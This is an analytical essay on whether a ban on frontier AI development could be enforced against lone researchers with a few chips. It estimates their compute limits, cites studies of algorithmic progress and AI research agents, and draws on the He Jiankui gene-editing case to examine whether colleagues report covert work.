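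If one person with such agents could build something dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor could no longer say that harm comes mainly from how people use AI, or count on large developers to reveal each danger first. They could still argue that society would need good defences more than ever, because some people would evade any ban. Those defences would help against attacks that a society can survive. Toner already limits her argument in this way, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than people, since nobody has experience of it.

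Belrose's position also depends on her optimism about alignment. She believes that developers can shape an AI's motives well because they can inspect and change every part of the network, and that training would almost certainly remove a secret plan to harm people. But a careless person working alone might not bother to give an AI good motives, and a malicious one would not want to. Belrose would have to concede that not policing such people is dangerous too. The better policy would then be the one that left fewer of them at work, and that might be a ban that stopped half of the careless researchers, even if it drove the rest underground.

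Opponents of surveillance would have to accept more of it. The screening program would still flag about 700 innocent people, but many citizens would tolerate that many mistaken investigations to prevent a catastrophe. Opponents could still reasonably insist on warrants, independent judges and compensation for people wrongly searched. Missed violators would matter more, however. If the program has a 90% chance of catching each of the ten violators, its chance of catching all ten is only about 35%. A government that had to catch every violator would want a more intrusive program, which is the escalation Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

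## How far one person can get without an institution

The amount of policing a halt would need depends on what people could achieve if they kept working despite it. Supporters of a ban fear that a few people with a few chips could eventually undo it. People who would control only computing power, or leave individuals alone, mostly doubt this. Some of the disagreement comes from treating four different jobs as one. An engineer who leaves a leading company after a shutdown might try to find a better training method, modify an open-weight model, train a frontier model from scratch, or direct many AI agents as a research staff. The same person might be able to do the first job but not the third.

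Suppose again that the engineer has sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep undeclared. Real training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so the estimates below assume that each H100 runs at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The draft's own estimate of the chips' speed is two and a half times higher because it assumes a faster, less precise number format.

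### Finding a better method

Scher cites a count in which about half of the methods in two leading models took less than eight H100s to develop. The count comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the first attempt to measure how much compute it takes to develop new methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had built into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the three earlier models behind them. He chose methods that developers had used, rather than those that other researchers cite most.

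For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate two quantities. The first was the total computation used to train every model for the paper, including versions with one part removed to see what that part contributed. The second was hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. Some authors supplied figures directly, and some papers gave too little information for an estimate.

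The table shows five of the methods. Barnett gives the computation and the hardware, and the last column applies the engineer's speed.

| Method | Total computation (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100-equivalents | Time on the engineer's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 23 minutes |
| The transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
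| RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 27 hours |
| ZeRO, which divides a large model among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips |

ZeRO is one of nine methods on the list that took almost no computation to develop. Many of these produce exactly the same result as an older procedure in less time, so a researcher can check that they work without training a whole model. They may still need a lot of hardware for a short time.

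Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would capping it at eight H100s. Even this probably overstates the effect, because researchers could have run their chips for longer or designed cheaper experiments. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments probably need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours such restrictions, but the estimates rest mostly on published papers that anyone can check.

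Eight H100s were enough for the experiments in about half of the papers Barnett studied. The research behind those papers took more computing, because it included failed ideas that authors seldom report. If a researcher tries nine bad ideas for every good one (an invented ratio), a method with 10²¹ FLOP of published experiments took 10²² in total. The engineer would need 18 days for that instead of two, which is still not long. Barnett also left out the later work of checking that a method still works in large models, and could not include methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

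The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Excluding methods that took almost none, the total has risen about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued to 2028, the median method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and the engineer would need five years to repeat the experiments behind it. But these figures describe what well-supplied researchers chose to use. Barnett thinks scarcity might push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop and work best in small models, which are the most useful to someone with sixteen chips.

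### Methods that pay off only at scale

A cheap discovery that works better in larger training runs may not help someone who can only do small ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) considered whether some methods have this property and judged the effect negligible. It estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

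Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Together, the components they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations, which they had not tested, reduced it by less than another factor of 10. The combined gain at small scale is therefore less than 100-fold, and the original estimate was over 200 times larger.

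Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. In small runs, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute to these two changes 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

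The transformer also appears on Barnett's list, and the engineer could repeat all of its original experiments in under two hours. Its advantage grew with scale, but it already gave an eightfold saving in small tests, which is easy to notice. Small experiments did not reveal the better rule for dividing compute, because it performs about as well as the old rule at that size. Researchers had derived the old rule partly from models that were too small. A lone researcher could therefore discover something like the transformer, but would probably miss an improvement like the better compute rule.

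This somewhat weakens the argument that ideas have little effect until somebody tests them at scale. Scale matters more for confirming and using a method than for thinking of it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little, so a private discovery would be most valuable to whoever has the largest cluster outside the agreement.

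Better data may help a small operation more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take the engineer 26 minutes each, better text had cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs only 3.7-fold. Someone who downloads an improved dataset benefits without doing any research, so a ban that covered methods but allowed people to publish better training data would miss much of the progress at this scale.

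### Modifying an open-weight model

The engineer can start by downloading an open-weight model, which puts them in a similar position to a developer who has finished pretraining and can concentrate on the later stages. In those stages, developers improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks, and the gains can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

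According to Barnett, those stages have generally needed much less compute than pretraining, though this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. The engineer could add 10²² FLOP of further training in 18 days and 10²³ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, in six months.

Nobody has shown how much of Anthropic's improvement a person could reproduce this way. Companies train on large private collections of problems and have staff who check that the model is learning what they intended. Changing how a model behaves is much easier than making it more capable. Yannic Kilcher changed GPT-J's behaviour by training it on a few years of message-board posts, but this did not make it better at science.

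Improving a freely available model is probably how a lone researcher would get the most capable system soonest, because another developer has already paid for the expensive initial training. The result depends mainly on how good the best free model is. That starting point improves every year as long as companies keep releasing models only a few months behind their best. If a halt stopped new releases, the researcher would have to keep improving the last model published before it.

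### Training a frontier model

At 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, a run of 10²² FLOP would take the engineer about 18 days, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about five years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in European law, would take fifty years, so nobody could train a frontier model on sixteen chips with today's methods.

Better methods could soon bring more capabilities within one person's reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The engineer's chips can perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take them a year once efficiency had risen fiftyfold. At the estimated rate, that rise would take log 50 ÷ log 6, or about 2.2 years.

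The answer depends heavily on the rate. The last row of this table spreads Gundlach and colleagues' upper limit for small training runs evenly over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Wait until 10²⁵ FLOP of capability takes the engineer one year |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 3.6 years |
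| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs only | At most 1.52-fold | At least 9.3 years |

The sixfold estimate assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. Under that assumption, someone with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from new methods. The true figure for the engineer probably lies between these extremes, since a year's work on sixteen H100s uses far more compute than the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues but far less than a frontier training run.

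The calculation also makes other assumptions that favor the engineer. A training run that occupies every chip for a year leaves no time for experiments or mistakes. Setting aside half the time for those would add about five months to the wait at the sixfold rate. And 10²⁵ FLOP may not be enough to match the best current models. In the replies to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that this year's better methods would cut that to about 10²⁶. That would take the engineer 500 years today. At the sixfold rate, the engineer could do it in a year after waiting about three and a half years.

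If companies had carried on, they would be far ahead by then, and the engineer's model would be ordinary. The same model would matter much more during a long halt, when it might be among the most capable systems in the world. But if the halt included research, the engineer would also wait longer, because the sixfold gain comes from thousands of people with large clusters who test each other's ideas and publish some of them. If a ban cut their effort to a tenth, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress fell in proportion, the wait would be 22 years instead of 2.2.

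A ban on publishing would slow the engineer further. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that small developers catch up with large ones partly because methods spread through the field, so they catch up more slowly when companies keep their methods secret. They still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely. Limits on chips alone would not stop people from publishing the results of small experiments.

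### Whether compute or algorithms drive progress

With only sixteen chips, the engineer will stay far behind if AI improves mainly through larger training runs. They could catch up faster if it improves mainly through better methods, because a method they remember would then be much more useful.

The case for compute comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). Thompson also worked on the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. They used a regression to divide the differences in performance among four causes: training compute, methods shared across the field, techniques particular to one company, and everything particular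 to one model.

Compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences at the frontier. The leading models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods made training only about 7.5 times as efficient. Mertens and colleagues therefore doubt that any company can stay ahead without access to more compute than its rivals.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to algorithms and disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish agrees and thinks progress could accelerate as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also thinks better compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration.

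Both sides may be right about the models they studied. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, before Anthropic released any of its 2026 models. They calculated compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, which suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring recent model in their data, scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while OpenAI's o3 scored 149 despite a worse pretraining result. Radar Digital cautions that these scores came from tests with different settings, but a gain like o3's would look like better methods in one analysis and might not appear in another.

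Credit is even harder to divide between design and compute when a method's benefit depends on scale. If using a transformer is equivalent to multiplying compute by eight in a small run and by 29 in a larger one, the extra gain requires both the design and the larger run.

Kaplan's figures also cover only the final training of each model, not the experiments that produced the methods. Anthropic's spending on compute suggests that those experiments were extensive, and McCandlish himself calls compute an important foundation for AI research. Anthropic's record is therefore weak evidence that a person with sixteen chips could have found the same methods, though it suggests that someone who already knew the methods could do more with those chips than outsiders had assumed.

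For the engineer, the most important result in the study by Mertens and colleagues concerns models well below the frontier. The least compute that a major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on the test fell 50-fold in about two years, from 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. On the engineer's chips, that cuts the time needed from seven and a half months to four and a half days. With smaller developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold, though one unusual model can determine a figure like that.

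This supports the fear that individuals will eventually be able to build models of any fixed level of ability. But some of the savings may depend on large models. Mertens and colleagues include among the companies' techniques training a smaller model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. If frontier training were halted, the engineer would have only the teachers that already exist.

### AI agents instead of colleagues

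A research group provides labour, such as writing code and running experiments, and judgement about which experiments are worth running. AI agents can already do much of the labour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this at METR by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours if a computer can check the answer, compared with about an hour in March 2025. This task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

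The models have more trouble with judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI capabilities, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

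Automated experiments are simple to set up when a single number can measure success. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a widely copied 630-line script in which a language model edits training code, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the result improves. A few Amazon engineers used it to work on book recommendations in early 2026 (科技行者, *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么*, 2026).

People have also worked this way alone. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, spent a few weeks building a similar loop in which Claude tried to improve file compression mostly without supervision. Smith chose the goal and a few conditions that every solution had to meet. Checking a research organisation's main result used to take a good deal of programming, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and let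 AI write practically all the code. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the task lengths were less certain. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, reports that a year of engineering and experiments in a small university laboratory now takes weeks or even days.

None of these people had to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tests more directly whether AI agents can do so. The researchers asked agents to find a technique as good as a recent one in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing it. The best attempt achieved 15% of the original technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents a system that handles a whole project, from the idea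 to the finished paper. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

Until their judgement improves, AI agents would help experienced lone researchers much more than inexperienced ones. A student with no research experience would get plenty of code but poor advice about what to try. An engineer from a leading AI company could decide what to try and leave most of the other work to the agents. The engineer would then have less reason to recruit helpers, each of whom might report the project.

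But agents can propose experiments much faster than sixteen chips can run them. A hundred experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each would take 18 days on all sixteen chips, or 36 days if the engineer used half the chips to run the agents.

Large companies have much more compute for testing what their agents suggest, so their results are weak evidence of what one person could achieve. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders cannot use that evidence to estimate how much of the acceleration would remain with sixteen chips.

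### What measurement would settle the dispute

AI companies could settle much of the argument over compute and algorithms with measurements they probably already make. Davidson suggests comparing old and new methods at the same scale. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the new methods seem about three times as efficient. But part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To measure the gain at a fixed scale, the company should also train a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

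Davidson wants this comparison to predict how quickly AI could improve itself, but it would be just as useful for judging what lone researchers can do if companies repeated it at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a year's new methods are six times as efficient as the old ones in a frontier run. If they are still five times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP, individuals would wait only slightly longer than the estimated 2.2 years, and supporters of a ban are right to worry. If they are only 1.5 times as efficient at that size, the wait would be closer to ten years, and controlling large clusters would achieve much more than its critics expect.

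To find out whether one person could also discover such methods, an evaluator could adapt Owen and Bye's test. Several experienced engineers would each get sixteen H100s, the best open-weight models as assistants, and six months to match a technique that the evaluator had kept from them. Researchers with a large cluster would then check whether the engineers' methods also worked at scale. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $175,000 per engineer. If most of the engineers came close to the original technique, it would be hard to argue that governments can safely ignore people working alone. If they did little better than the agents' 15%, the case for monitoring thousands of researchers would be much weaker, though the evaluator would have to repeat the test as the agents improved.

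## Whether colleagues speak up: the gene-edited babies of 2018

Even someone who works alone may talk about the work. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project, and people who rely on scientists' norms also expect colleagues to object. Both views depend on what people do when a friend or former student tells them about dangerous work.

The best-documented example comes from gene editing. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Dozens of people outside his team already knew or suspected. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) gives the fullest account of what they did, and it names nobody who alerted a regulator.

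### The experiment

He Jiankui earned his doctorate under Michael Deem at Rice University in Houston, then worked at Stanford University under Stephen Quake, a specialist in reading DNA. In 2012 he joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He also founded Direct Genomics, which licensed a DNA-sequencing technique Quake had invented.

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to edit embryos' CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. A few people inherit a version of the gene that doesn't work and seem to resist the virus, and he wanted to give the embryos the same resistance. This was germline editing, so the children could pass the change on to their descendants.

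He Jiankui recruited couples for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) through an AIDS group in Beijing. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not. The medical case for editing their embryos was weak, because washing the sperm already kept the fathers from infecting their children, and some strains of HIV can infect cells without CCR5. He argued that the parents had suffered from the stigma of HIV and wanted to protect their children from it for life.

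In March 2017, He Jiankui submitted an ethics application to a hospital in Shenzhen. The form carried the signatures of seven committee members, including the chairman, who had once been a director of Direct Genomics. After the story broke, the hospital denied that the committee had met and said it suspected forgery. A court later found that He Jiankui and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and misled doctors into unknowingly implanting edited embryos. It also found that other people had taken medical tests in the parents' place. Chinese rules normally kept men with HIV from having children by IVF, so testing the fathers themselves could have ended the project.

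The deceived doctors did not know there was anything to report. A cloud company would be in the same position if it rented chips to an engineer who lied about what they were for.

He Jiankui went on unpaid leave from his university in February 2018, and the university later said that he had worked off campus without its knowledge. Provincial investigators concluded that he had raised money himself to avoid supervision, although documents that surfaced in 2019 suggested that the government might have paid for part of the work. His small team made him less isolated than the engineer with sixteen H100s, but no institution has admitted approving the experiment.

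The first attempt to start a pregnancy failed. In April 2018 He Jiankui told several confidants that a woman was pregnant, and the twins, Lulu and Nana, were born in October. According to his own data, one twin had the change in both copies of the gene, while the other had it in only one and would not be protected from HIV. A second woman was in early pregnancy by late November, and her child was born in 2019.

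### Exposed by wanting credit

He Jiankui always intended to reveal the experiment eventually. He hired an American publicist, Ryan Ferrell, who helped him plan to announce it a month or two after a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong that November. A scientific paper would appear at the same time as an exclusive report by the Associated Press.

Without telling Ferrell, he also described the project in China's official registry of clinical trials. Registration lets other scientists see what a trial was meant to test, and many medical journals will not publish a trial without it. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, found the entry and published the story just before the summit. Other reporters then called He Jiankui, and the Associated Press, realizing it would lose its exclusive, published the story it had prepared. He Jiankui put five unfinished videos on YouTube.

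The summit's organisers had invited He Jiankui without knowing about the babies. According to a transcript on diyhpl.us, the chairman of his session told the audience that the slides he had received in advance contained nothing about implanted embryos. The day after the talk, Chinese authorities suspended all of He Jiankui's research.

He exposed himself because he wanted recognition, which requires evidence that other people can check. An AI researcher who wanted to be known for a discovery would be under similar pressure, and Scher expects some people who break a ban to publish. The case suggests that researchers who want recognition are the easiest to catch, because someone who planned to sell a training method quietly or use a model privately would have no reason to register or announce anything.

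The exposure also came late, 17 months after He Jiankui first met with prospective parents. It was still useful because officials could stop the trial before it produced more than three children. If an AI researcher sought credit by publishing a model or a method, exposure would come too late to contain what was published.

### Who knew beforehand

Ferrell later counted about sixty people who had no part in the study but knew or suspected what was happening. He called them the "circle of trust". They included a Nobel laureate, business executives, scientists who had helped write an influential American report on gene editing, and at least one Chinese politician. The table covers seven whose conduct Science describes in some detail.

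| Confidant | What he learned from He Jiankui | What he did | What he said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Discouraged the experiment, then urged him to get proper ethical and regulatory approval | That he did not approve of the experiment |
| Bill Efcavitch, adviser to Direct Genomics | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Asked why he would risk his career | That he had secretly hoped the experiment would fail |
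| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | In August 2017, that he wanted investors for an embryo-editing company | Told him to deal with the ethics, and approached investors | That the technique was too crude but germline editing was inevitable |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford doctor | In January 2018, that an ethics panel had approved the study | Spent at least half an hour telling him why it was wrong | That he assumed he had changed his mind |
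| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | That he wanted to do the experiment, but not that it had begun | Tried repeatedly to dissuade him | That everyone should admit what they knew |
| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected, and asked not to hear any more about it | That one of the company's investors had asked him to advise it |
| Pei Duanqing, stem-cell scientist | According to two unnamed sources, the implanted embryos, a few months before the summit | Strongly criticised the work, according to the same sources | Nothing, because of the official investigation |

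These men voiced their doubts to He Jiankui himself. Mello told him that he was "risking the health of the child" and that the treatment would feed the stigma it was supposed to relieve. Mello nevertheless stayed on as an adviser to the company, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019). Quake had argued against the experiment, yet his reply to the news of the pregnancy began, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

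Deem's role is more disputed. A video shows him at the first consent meeting, in June 2017, across the table from He Jiankui and two couples. Deem told the Associated Press that he had been in China when potential participants gave their consent, and that he thought they understood the risks. His lawyers later said that he had not met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos were edited. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist who sat beside Deem, told Science that they had been chatting about something else and that he did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos.

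Another confidant, John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, met He Jiankui in August 2018 to discuss opening a clinic together in China. Zhang first told Science that he barely knew him. When the reporter presented details of their meetings, Zhang confirmed the talks but said he had nothing to do with the babies and considered CRISPR too unreliable for such work.

Some leading figures in the field knew much less. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory first showed how to use CRISPR as an editing tool, had invited He Jiankui to a small meeting in January 2017. There he called it "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems. Doudna learned about the babies only a few days before the public did, from an email with the subject line "Babies born", which she at first thought was a joke.

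How much a report could have prevented depended on when each person found out. Quake, Efcavitch and Lombardi knew of the plan before the first pregnancy began, so a report from one of them might have prevented all three births. By April 2018 the twins had already been conceived, but the second woman was probably not yet pregnant, so a complaint that spring might still have prevented the third child's birth.

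The universities' inquiries did little to explain why nobody complained. He Jiankui's university accused Quake of giving instructions for the experiment. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three, but released no details. Rice was still investigating Deem in August 2019. Later that year, MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) called the accounts from American researchers and universities incomplete or equivocal.

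### Why they kept quiet

One explanation for the silence is doubt. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) recounts that scientists who had spoken with He Jiankui said they felt uneasy but didn't know what he intended. Porteus saw him sit silently, his face flushed, and concluded that the argument had worked. By then He Jiankui had already tried to start one pregnancy and was asking for advice about something he had begun months earlier.

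Confidentiality also made it harder for colleagues to speak up. Scientists often tell each other about unpublished work and expect the listener not to repeat it, because a rival could use it. This convention is usually good for research, but it also protects someone who describes a dangerous plan. He Jiankui seems to have been less bound by it than others were, since he wrote a blog post about the private January 2017 meeting even though the participants had agreed not to reveal who was there.

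People who wanted to report him had no obvious place to do so. An American could have written to the hospital, but its committee seemed to have approved the study. The other option was to write to a university or ministry in China, where the American might not have known anyone. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, called for an international body to receive such reports.

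It was unclear whether He Jiankui was breaking a rule. According to *Science*, regulations in many countries, including China, arguably prohibit germline editing, but some of the language is vague. In early 2017 the US National Academies had concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions. He Jiankui later insisted that he had met all of them, which astonished Alta Charo, a legal scholar who had helped write them.

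Personal ties probably mattered too. Deem, Yu, Efcavitch and Mello all advised Direct Genomics, and a scandal could have ruined the company. Nobody has shown that this kept any of them quiet. Hurlbut had a more sympathetic reason to stay in touch, since he hoped friendship would give him enough influence to prevent something foolish. If he had reported He Jiankui based only on a plan, he would have lost that influence and might have achieved nothing.

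A report to the authorities might also have failed, because some officials may already have known about the work. In a text message that Science obtained, He Jiankui said he had discussed with a "Mayor Xie" when to announce the births. Two people close to He Jiankui identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, thinks the Chinese government must have known all along, because he considers its surveillance the best in the world and He Jiankui wasn't especially secretive. That is only an inference, and the official investigation said He Jiankui had evaded supervision.

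It is discouraging that so many people who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing stayed silent. If each of sixty confidants had independently had a 5% chance of alerting an authority, the chance of at least one warning would have been about 95%. This calculation is rough, because the confidants were not independent and some had only suspicions, but it suggests that a typical confidant was quite unlikely to report him.

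A lone AI researcher might have far fewer confidants. With only three, each with the same 5% chance of speaking up, the chance of a warning is 14%. If clear rules and a trusted office raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of a warning would rise to 66%. Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect people who came forward, and an explicit ban would make violations easier to recognise. Neither would prompt a report from a friend who thinks the researcher is only talking, or who believes a good argument has already settled the matter.

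### A rogue, or a product of the system?

Investigators in Guangdong province blamed He Jiankui and said he had defied government bans "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote a book about the affair, also places much of the responsibility on him, and argues that He Jiankui had no expertise in human reproduction, genetics or genome editing. Greely says in the Financial Times article *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026) that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity to do it".

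That remark supports two conclusions. If so many people could have done it and only one did, most scientists showed restraint and He Jiankui was unusual. But a safeguard that depends on every one of those people being sensible will eventually fail, and so will one that depends on the restraint of thousands of engineers who could continue AI research on a few chips.

Others look at the people and institutions that encouraged him. He belonged to the Chinese government's prestigious Thousand Talents Program, and he liked Shenzhen because it was generous to start-ups. One Chinese academic interviewed in WABE's *Gene-Editing Scientist's 'Actions Are A Product Of Modern China'* blamed a culture in which people think only of success, not of whether they achieve it legally or ethically. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) likewise examines both the man who carried out the experiment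 and the conditions surrounding it.

In Nature in 2019, the bioethicists Zhai Xiaomei, Lei Ruipeng and Qiu Renzong, with a colleague, called on China to "reboot" its ethics governance. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* lists their six concerns as regulation, registration, monitoring, information sharing, education and preventing discrimination. These proposals would change the institutions around every researcher, including those who would never do what He Jiankui did.

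American institutions also received some of the blame. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that the National Academies' report encouraged He Jiankui by not prohibiting such work clearly enough. Two people who helped write the report disagree. Richard Hynes points out that He Jiankui ignored its strict criteria, and Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. Charo may well be right about He Jiankui, but a clear prohibition could have had more effect on the sixty people who knew.

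More recent cases favour the second reading. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died within days of receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that was not life-threatening. Her parents had paid $860,000 to have the treatment developed. The journalist Jane Qiu (2026) reports in *What China’s Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that a leading hospital approved the treatment before it had the results of safety tests in monkeys, which showed liver and kidney damage. The researchers then published their laboratory findings in Nature without mentioning the death.

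In July 2026, an investigation by Science revealed the death, and the Shanghai government confirmed the failings in November. The lead scientist has since lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). In August, the health news site STAT reported another death, which had gone undisclosed for about 15 months.

Neither treatment altered embryos, and the Shanghai researchers had a hospital's approval, so these were not lone researchers working in secret. But many colleagues must have known about each death, and the public learned of both from journalists. Qiu concludes that regulation alone will not solve the problem. An AI company that rewards staff mainly for speed might likewise find that a rule is not enough to get them to report a colleague who has ignored a shutdown.

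### Punishment and new rules

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December that year, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) adds that the trial was secret and that he received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.

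The court also convicted two colleagues. One received two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. The other received a suspended 18-month sentence and a fine of 500,000 yuan. No scientists stood trial for having known about the experiment without taking part in it.

All three defendants were guilty of "illegal medical practice", because they had treated patients without a doctor's licence. The Associated Press article *Chinese researcher claims first gene-edited babies* noted at the time that China had banned human cloning but not specifically gene editing, so the prosecutors needed this charge. AI researchers need no licence to train a model, so prosecutors could not charge them with working without one.

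China closed the gap with an amendment to its criminal law that took effect in March 2021. Implanting a gene-edited embryo in a person is now a crime in itself, with a maximum sentence of seven years, but scientists may still edit human embryos in the laboratory. This line is fairly easy to apply because implantation is a single act that involves a patient. AI development has no equally clear line between research and use, since a person can run a model on the chips that trained it as soon as training ends.

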